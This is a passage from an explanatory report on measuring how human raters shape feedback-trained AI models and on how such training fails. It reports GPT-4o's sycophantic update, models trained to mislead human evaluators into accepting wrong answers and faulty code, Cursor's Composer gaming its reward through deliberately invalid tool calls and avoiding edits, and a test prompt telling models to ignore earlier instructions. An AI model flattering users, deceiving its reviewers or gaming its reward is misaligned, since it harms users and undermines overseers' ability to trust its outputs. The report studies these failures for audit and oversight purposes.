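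Testing whole groups is more practical. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked what a model would learn from only one group's ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained a separate model on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven starting models.

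Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. In all three comparisons, the model with the better score was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly.

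These effects are small, and another language model did the scoring, although it agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. People in the same group also often disagreed with each other, so "liberal raters" did not supply a single liberal view. The researchers' choices made a larger difference. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 when they kept only the majority rating for each answer. That 8-point gap is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

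Retraining can't fully measure the ten raters' influence when a developer has run several rounds of labelling. Without those raters in the first round, the first model would have been slightly different, and labellers in the second round would have judged different answers. Nobody has those judgements, so retraining on the remaining labels captures the ten raters' direct influence but misses their effect on later rounds. Removing labels also leaves less data, so the developer should compare the result with a model retrained after dropping the same number of labels at random.

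### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining. It calculates how the model's parameters would move if the example counted very slightly more, and how that movement would affect some behaviour of interest. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to preference labels and reward models. For label i, the formula is

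I(i) = −∇L(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The terms are:

- θ: the parameters of the trained reward model.
- ∇ℓᵢ(θ): the gradient of the model's error on label i, which shows how that error responds to a small change in each parameter.
- H: the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training error curves around θ. Where it curves steeply, the labels as a whole hold the parameters in place. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
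- ∇L(θ): the gradient of the error on a separate test set, which the assessor chooses to represent the behaviour of interest. The ᵀ means that this list of numbers multiplies the rest of the formula to give a single number.

A positive score means that giving the label more weight would increase the model's test error. Removing the label from a training set of n labels changes that error by about −I(i)/n.

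In the loan case, the only parameter is the gap between the scores of A and B, which starts at 0.85. H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a vote for A has a gradient of −0.3. Removing one such vote should therefore lower the gap by 0.3/(0.21 × 100), or about 0.014, and removing ten should lower it by 0.14. The next table compares estimates made this way with the exact results, for b = 0.5 and a starting model that favours neither answer.

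| Change to the 70/30 split | Estimated share of A | Exact share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 10 raters who chose A | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| The same 10 choose B instead | 68% | 69% |
| Remove 60 raters who chose A | 50% | 10% |

The estimate is a linear approximation around the current model, so it works well for predicting the effect of removing a few raters but fails badly when most of them are removed. Assessors should not rely on it to find out what a model would be like without its largest labelling contractor.

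Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can find biased labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which people had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were, and reversed 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers. They trained a reward model on the altered data and scored each label against a test set of concise, helpful answers. When comparing a reversed label with an untouched one, the method ranked the reversed label as more harmful 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For labels reversed to favour flattery, the figure was 71 per cent.

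In the original dataset, without any reversed labels, people checked the 100 labels with the most harmful scores and judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. They judged another 38 to be right and found no clear winner in the other 15. A bad score is a reason to check a label, but it would be unfair to discipline a labeller because of one.

The method is fast enough for routine use. Preparing 100,000 labels took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took about a minute and a half. Its main weakness is that the scores depend on the test set. When Min and colleagues used a test set from a different dataset, the 80 per cent figure fell to 62. They also measured influence only on the reward model, so a developer who wants to know the effect on the chatbot would also have to account for another stage of training.

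There are deeper doubts about what influence scores measure in large neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the error is at a minimum, and training usually stops before that. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that the usual mathematical repairs make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example. They tested three versions of the method as follows:

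1. They chose something a language model can learn, such as a grammatical pattern or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.
2. They removed the training sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest.
3. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first model had evidently learned those from the removed sentences.
4. They checked whether the influence method ranked those sentences among the ten most influential.

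For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten were sentences of the right kind. For sentences with words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, but a simple search for matching words found them perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent with one collection of text and 26 per cent with Wikipedia.

Some of the apparent misses were relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and a model may well learn from those too. The models were small and trained on ordinary text instead of preference labels, so the percentages may not carry over to a modern chatbot. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair payment for data and "unwarranted blame". The safest use of influence scores is to choose groups of labels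 to test by retraining the model without them.

### Shapley-style values

Removing one group's labels at a time underestimates their influence when two groups teach the model the same thing. Suppose two agencies both reward a pharmacy chatbot for telling users when to see a doctor. The chatbot does this in 10 per cent of answers when trained with neither agency's labels, and in 90 per cent when trained with one or both sets. Removing either agency's labels alone changes nothing, so each agency appears to have no influence, although together they raise the rate by 80 percentage points.

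The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, solves this by averaging. Whichever agency joins first adds 80 points, and whichever joins second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a value of 40. For n sources of data, the value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of sources that leaves out i, |S| is the number of sources in it, and v(S) is the measured behaviour of a model trained on S. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The sum runs over every such S. The values of all the sources add up to the total change from training.

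This method requires a lot of training, because v needs a trained model for every combination of sources, or 511 training runs for nine sources. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduced this to nine. They trained one model per source and recorded how much each source changed the log-probability of each answer. They then added up these changes to predict the effect of a combination. In tests on four families of models, the errors were no more than twice the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

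The shortcut describes a model trained on one source after another, but many developers mix their sources first. Suppose two agencies each supply 100 raters who split 70 to 30 on the loan question. The combined raters still split 70 to 30, and with b at 0.5 the share of A is 84 per cent. If the developer instead trained the model to completion on the first agency's labels and then on the second's, the second round would multiply the odds again, and A's share would be about 97 per cent. An assessor should check that the method matches how the developer trained the model.

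The values also depend on how one scores behaviour. Tamine and colleagues scored answers with three reward models and found that the sources' values were broadly consistent across the models but not identical. Their sources contained an AI system's preferences, so the experiment shows how to divide credit between datasets but not how much people contributed.

Even with all 511 runs, a Shapley value is an average over models that nobody uses. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) proposes tracking the run that produced the actual model. At each step, the method credits every training example with its share of the reduction in error. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), this requires the developer to have the test data before training starts. An auditor who raises a new concern a year later, such as advice about family loans, can't apply the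 method to the finished run.

### Comparing checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, during training. Asking the same questions before and after a stage of training shows how the model changed during that stage, and takes only the time needed to generate the answers. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything in the stage, including the labels, the instructions and the value of b. To isolate the raters' influence, the developer has to run an experiment that varies only their judgements.

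In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the examples from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They trained three language models on each, using several methods, and tested them on a fixed set of questions.

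Every method exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. A model trained on a 70/30 mixture matched the larger group's answer on more than 70 per cent of the questions where it matched either group's. The exaggeration was smaller when training ended with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers, and when models reasoned before answering. The exaggeration fits the loan example, although the researchers gave models whole groups' majority answers rather than individual raters' labels.

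They also tried to undo a political leaning by training the model further on a balanced mixture. This worked when the model was trained to imitate example answers, but DPO, which learns directly from preference labels, left the leaning almost unchanged. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when the other side had a clear majority in the data. A developer who hires a balanced panel of raters to correct a model may therefore find that their ratings hardly change its leaning.

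Models trained differently can get the same score on a fixed set of questions. In one test, a prompt told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Models that had been neutral throughout two-stage training switched answers on 58 per cent of the relevant questions, while models that had started with a clear leaning and become neutral later switched on only 5 to 7 per cent. The first judgements used in training still affected how the models behaved under pressure, and the fixed questions alone would not have revealed this effect.

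*Value Drifts* (2025) also traces when a model's values change. It found that training on example answers set the model's values, and that later training on widely used preference datasets changed them very little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually express similar values, so the model learns little about values from choosing between them. When the researchers made pairs with clearly opposed values, preference training could override what the model had learned earlier. Liu and colleagues' pairs set one group's answer against the other's, which probably explains why they saw strong effects from DPO.

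### Participation, change and intention

The number of people who gave feedback, which companies often report, is a poor measure of how much those people changed the model. If a company collects 50,000 comparisons of polite answers that all recommend the same thing, the labellers may improve the model's tone but have no effect on its advice.

Participants also do not all have equal influence. MultiPref, a public dataset of preferences from 227 people, records who supplied each label. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that uses these records to estimate each person's reliability. The method gave most people high weight and noticeably reduced the weight of some others, and the trained models did better on a standard test. A count of participants does not measure these differences in influence, since it is 227 with or without the weighting.

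A large change in people's judgements can also produce only a small change in the model. Min and colleagues simulated a labeller who wrongly valued some qualities of an answer over others, and used influence scores to correct the labeller's priorities. The labeller's agreement with an expert rose by 15.8 per cent, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on the labels rose by only 2.2 per cent.

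Finally, a model can change a great deal in ways its labellers did not intend. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, comparing people's choices with those of models trained to predict people's preferences. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models had learned from human labels to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

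To find out whether training did what people wanted, the developer has to ask people again. New raters can compare answers from before and after training without knowing which model wrote them. If the aim is to make the chatbot mention the risks of lending to relatives, the developer should state that aim before training and measure it separately from general approval.

### What an outsider can find out

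A journalist or regulator without access to the training data can still ask a model questions. To find out whether an update changed the loan advice, she could collect 1,000 answers from each version. She would probably detect a difference between 84 and 80 per cent, which would be more than twice its standard error. With only 100 answers from each, she could easily miss it. She needs to save answers regularly, because the company may withdraw the old version on the day it releases the new one.

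A chatbot's answers alone don't show how much its raters influenced it. If a chatbot recommends A 84 per cent of the time, 70 of 100 raters might have preferred A, with b at 0.5, or 54 of 100 might have, with b at 0.1. The starting model might also have recommended A that often already, and the raters might have changed nothing.

Outsiders can also measure whose opinions a model resembles. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of different social groups. The reward models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's view was not enough to fix this.

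A model's resemblance to a group of people is weak evidence that they influenced it. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgements of online content with those of individual human annotators, and counted which groups had the most members close to each model. On one dataset, a small Llama model was closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model to men aged 18 to 30 from Arab cultures. These matches don't show that such men trained the models, because a model's judgements can match those of people who never labelled data for it. They can also differ from the views of people who did, if those people were instructed to set their own views aside.

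### Records that an auditor needs

An auditor who can see the developer's files can measure more, but only if the developer kept the right ones. The table lists the minimum set of files.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Label provenance: a code for each rater, the employer, the date, and whether a person or a model gave the label | Remove one person's or group's labels and retrain |
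| Every version of the rater instructions | Separate the raters' views from the rules they applied |
| Data versions, including labels that the developer excluded or gave less weight | Rebuild the exact training set behind a given model |
| Reward-model versions, with the starting checkpoint and training settings such as b | Find out which labels shaped which scores, and repeat the training |
| Release decisions | Establish which version users received, and when |

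Developers often lose the record of which rater gave each label. If a dataset gives only the winning answer in each pair, nobody can later remove the labels from ten raters at one agency. Keeping a code for each rater creates a privacy risk, since an auditor could use the codes to build a profile of one worker's biases. *BA-DPO* (2026) recommends treating both the codes and any estimates of a person's bias as personal data. Developers need only the codes for retraining, so the labelling company can hold the list that links them to names.

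Provenance should also cover answers written by models. Liu and colleagues had politically slanted models answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired some of the slant even though the training data contained no opinion questions. An auditor who checked only the opinion labels would have missed the source of the slant.

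Excluded labels matter because the choice to exclude them is a human judgement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests leaving out raters whose answers are inconsistent and questions where small changes in wording alter the result. That may well improve the data, but whoever sets the threshold for consistency decides whose views the model learns from. If the developer deletes the excluded labels, the auditor can't test what difference the threshold made.

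Release decisions determine which version of a model people use. Suppose the developer trained a version without the ten raters' labels in March, found that it gave worse advice on other subjects, and kept the old version in service. Comparing the March version with the old one would show how much influence the ten had, and the release record would confirm that users were still getting answers shaped by their labels.

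## How training on human feedback goes wrong

Developers train models on people's approval because they can collect it, but approval is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is true or good for the reader. A training cycle can therefore make a model worse even when every labeller is careful and the software works as designed. An auditor can use good records to find out whose judgements shaped a model, but not whether those judgements improved it.

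### When people reward agreement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy in a language model means affirming what a user believes or feels even when this conflicts with the facts or sound judgement.

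OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Its developers decide how much each signal counts. For this update, they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model uses memory and gave it fresher data.

Each change to GPT‑4o had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from earlier the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

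The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who try each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, managers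 could have known what the problem was before releasing the update.

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and has since called that the wrong decision. Four employees said users in the A/B test had also been more likely to come back each day, and the product team treated this daily return rate as important. Neither account names the person who made the final decision, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

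By Sunday, complaints and internal monitoring had made the problem obvious. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

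"User feedback" is too simple an explanation for the episode, because several groups influenced it in different ways:

| Group | Influence on the model's training | Influence on its release |
|---|---|---|
| Users who clicked a thumb | Supplied one of the reward signals | None |
| Engineers | Added that signal and set its weight | Put forward the version |
| Users in the A/B test | None on this version | Supplied the evidence in its favour |
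| Expert testers | None on this version | Warned, but could not block it |
| Managers | Set the product's goals | Gate |
| Users after the launch | None on this version | Complained, which hastened the withdrawal |

Users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down were rating individual answers, not voting for a flattering chatbot. OpenAI decided what to do with those ratings, and it has acknowledged in writing that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

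OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. This gives the testers' warnings more weight, but managers still make the decision and have targets to meet. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the company faced severe competitive pressure and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

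### How a mild preference becomes a habit

A slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a very agreeable model. Suppose a user tells a pharmacy chatbot that antibiotics cure flu, and the starting model agrees with him in 20 per cent of its answers. If 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that agrees, the formula from the loan example multiplies the odds of agreement by (60/40)^(1/b). The chatbot would then agree 36 per cent of the time with the penalty b at 0.5, and 94 per cent of the time with b at 0.1.

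In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeable answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. If training changes the model only slightly, a developer can predict whether this agreement will rise or fall by comparing the average scores of answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user.

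Under stronger training, a type of answer can become more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every correction scores 0.5. Of every 100 agreeable answers, 99 score 0 and one, which is beautifully written, scores 2, so their average is only 0.02. With b at 1, agreement falls from 50 to 39 per cent, but when training is stronger, with b at 0.2, it rises to 95 per cent, and nearly all the agreeable answers are copies of the beautifully written one.

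In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agreeable answers often received higher rewards than other answers, and such differences in reward shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeable answers, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy more common. The developer needs a way to recognise agreement, and the penalty does not remove any sycophancy already in the starting model.

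*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that choosing the better of two answers reduces a complicated judgement to a single comparison, which loses much of the judgement but keeps the link between agreement and apparent quality. It concludes that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. More labels from the same raters would indeed only measure their preference for agreement more precisely. But a penalty for sycophancy adds information that the comparisons lack, and so would raters who checked facts, such as whether antibiotics cure flu, before choosing.

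### When the score rises and quality falls

Even if raters judged perfectly, the reward model would score some answers wrongly because it learns from a limited number of their choices. Training favours high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off or falls.

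Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation without paying for huge numbers of human labels. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check the language model's answers.

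Quality first rose and later fell. In one of their two methods, the language model writes many answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in quality, d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, quality peaks when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. The researchers fitted the first formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

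Random errors alone would probably not cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if they were the only problem, quality should keep rising, though more slowly than the score. The fall suggests that training also produced answers that the reward model systematically overrates. Larger reward models and more labels helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

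Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping training early, because quality depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in quality for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

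Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the safe distance depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is how far the developer allows the model to diverge from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much the answers vary in quality. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), allowing more divergence cannot raise the limit and may do harm.

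More labels help, but slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the labels by only 11 per cent. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The judge was again a large reward model, so the law describes how well small models imitate a large one, but it is less certain how well it describes their imitation of people.

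Rubrics have not removed the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions and tested on a harder set from another source. Its score for true quality peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score rose to 72 per cent. A developer watching only the training score would have missed the decline.

The gap between the training score and an independent judge's score is the main thing to monitor. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) presents a method that relies less on the training score when it seems unreliable. With this method, the training score fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549, but the answers improved according to the independent judge.

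The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the new model's answers, where the old reward model is least reliable. *CARE* (2026) calls this costly and slow for human feedback, and proposes a similar remedy for rubrics, which is to revise them as the model finds loopholes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of labelling, again using a reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank over the rounds, but some remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains tapered off after the third. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far training could go. Models started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

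### When training fools the judges

All of these tests rely on a judge that training has not corrupted, and people may not meet that condition. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether feedback training could teach a model to convince the people checking its answers that wrong ones are correct.

In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct decisions, and they did not know whether an output was produced before or after feedback training.

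People without time limits had already settled the correct answers and written thorough tests for the programs, so the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments. After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely increased.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
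|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss, even though they put in as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

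After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. The researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward was artificial, but it agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with one another.

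When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The misleading behavior therefore came mainly from the reward, and feedback training need not cause it. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current products.

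*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports similar evidence from law, describing a legal model whose training score rose while its accuracy collapsed. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. A hurried reader might mistake these features for competence, though they don't prove that a lawyer would believe the wrong answers.

A training cycle can therefore weaken the later review of single decisions. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 programs a month, of which 100 are faulty. At the rates in Wen and colleagues' experiment, they would let through about 30 faulty programs before feedback training and about 48 after it, even if the reviewers, their instructions and their time limit stayed the same. After training, they would also reject fewer programs overall, and a manager might well take the lower override rate as proof that the model had improved.

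Planted errors would reveal the problem if they resemble the mistakes the current version makes. Mistakes collected from an old version may be much easier to spot. After every release, the assessor should plant errors taken from the version in service and measure the catch rate again.

### What one round passes on to the next

Early choices can also survive in later models after people have forgotten them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often. The increase did not look alarming, but it became much bigger with GPT-5.4.

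Most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", a setting users could choose if they wanted a playful chatbot. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that of all other responses. Developers had created a reward to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

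The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting, probably because training on one style affected the model's style in general. OpenAI also reused some of the models' answers as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so engineers added an instruction to OpenAI's coding product to suppress mentions of the creatures.

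No labeller's preference explains the goblins, because nobody had asked for them. A developer's decision about style affected a reward, then a model's answers, then a new training set, and finally users who had never chosen that style. A less conspicuous habit, such as slightly overstating the safety of a medicine, could spread the same way and take much longer to notice.

Old instructions can also continue to influence training after the developer changes them. Suppose raters of the pharmacy chatbot supply 10,000 comparisons in each of three rounds, and 80 per cent of their choices favour short answers, as the instructions require. The developer then decides that answers should include more warnings. In a fourth round of 10,000, 80 per cent of the choices favour longer answers. If the developer trains a new reward model on all four rounds, 65 per cent of the labels still favour short answers,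 so the reward model will continue to reward brevity.

Wolf and colleagues found that combining the labels from all four rounds worked much better than the alternatives, but their simulated labeller's preferences did not change between rounds. When raters or instructions change, the developer should mark the old labels that no longer apply and compare models trained with and without them.

To detect drift, a developer needs a test that stays the same from version to version. For the pharmacy chatbot, pharmacists might write 500 questions and take as long as they need to agree on what a correct answer must contain. The developer keeps these questions out of training and tests every version on them. If a new version gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right, and only 5 right that the old one got wrong, it is probably worse, however much users like it.

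The legal model shows how early such a test can give warning. On 84 questions kept out of training, the model got 42 right at step 15 of 476, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45, while its training score rose. The drop of five by step 30 could easily be chance, but the drop of 14 by step 45 is harder to explain that way. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

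When there is no agreed standard for answers, raters' judgments may drift too. To check for this, the developer can mix some of the first version's answers, unlabelled, among the new ones. If raters reject many old answers that earlier raters accepted, the raters or their instructions have changed, which may explain some of the apparent change in the model. Having several raters judge each answer also helps to distinguish a change in the model from ordinary disagreement between people.

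A fixed test finds only the problems its questions cover. OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in April 2025 because they did not track it, and few people would have thought to test how often a model mentions goblins. Developers should keep old versions of a model, add questions when a new problem appears, and run the old versions on those questions too. If developers repeatedly choose between versions by their scores on the same 500 questions, those questions become part of the training cycle even though no model trains on them. A second set of questions, used only before a release, would guard against this.

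### What feedback training still achieves

Feedback training is still worth using despite these problems. Because of it, labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model's outputs to those of a version of GPT-3 over 100 times its size. It can also teach things that are hard to specify in a formula, like the simulated robot's backflip.

The InstructGPT result rests on labellers' approval, which Wen and colleagues found unreliable. But approval is better evidence for some qualities than for others. A labeller can quickly see whether a model wrote the three-line summary she asked for, but she may need an hour to find out whether a long legal argument is sound. The medical model in *Rubric Dropout* improved on both the independent and training scores for its first 240 steps. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

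Better evaluation helps most with errors that people could catch with more time or better tools. If raters look up facts and run thorough tests, a model is rewarded less for false but pleasing answers. An independent test can also show when to stop training, which limits the damage from over-optimisation, and a fixed test can reveal drift. Better evaluation will not settle questions such as whether to lend money to a brother, because raters can disagree about that without making an error.

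## When review decisions become training data

A person who decides one case may also be labelling it for the next version of the model. On the example platform, a moderator's verdict decides what happens to a post and helps train next month's model. When a driver takes the wheel from a self-driving system to avoid a hazard, the manufacturer may keep the recording as an example of what the system should have done. When a programmer accepts a line of code from an AI assistant, the line goes into her file, and the assistant's developer may count her acceptance as a reward in training.

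Developers get these labels with almost no extra effort, since people make the decisions anyway. Suksakul and colleagues mention accept and reject buttons as a way to create "traceable supervision signals" for improving a model. But the people pressing the buttons are trying to finish their own work. The driver may have taken over because of a cyclist or because she wanted to stop for petrol, and the recording may not show which.

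### A code editor that learns from its users

Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on how users respond to the models' suggestions. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit each time she types a character or moves the cursor, and shows the prediction if the model is confident enough. The suggestion goes into her code only if she presses the Tab key, so her choice controls that edit and may also train the model. The results below are the company's own claims.

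Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports over 400 million requests a day and gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward teaches the model to show a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Programmers' responses provide the evidence about p, but Cursor's engineers choose the threshold, and so decide how many unwanted suggestions to allow. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

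The method requires responses to the version being trained, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other providers instead train on fixed datasets or pay labellers, and release a new model every few months.

Cursor says the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. If both percentages are relative, the new model would show 790 and programmers would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. On these figures, the model mainly learned when to show nothing. That makes it less distracting, but its suggestions are not necessarily better code.

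*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle for Composer, a Cursor model that can edit files and run commands. Every five hours or so, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version for serious faults before releasing it. In an A/B test, reported without margins of error, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent.

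Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards during training. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. An invalid call could therefore never earn a negative reward, so the model learned to produce one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

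Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done are less forgiving. The argument is convincing for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that someone finds six months later may have earned the same reward as sound code.

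Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts and editor actions only if the user turns Privacy Mode off. A programmer with Privacy Mode on still decides every edit, but Cursor does not train on those decisions. Companies with confidential code have the most reason to keep Privacy Mode on, so Cursor's models may learn least from their programmers.

### How a missed error becomes a confirmed label

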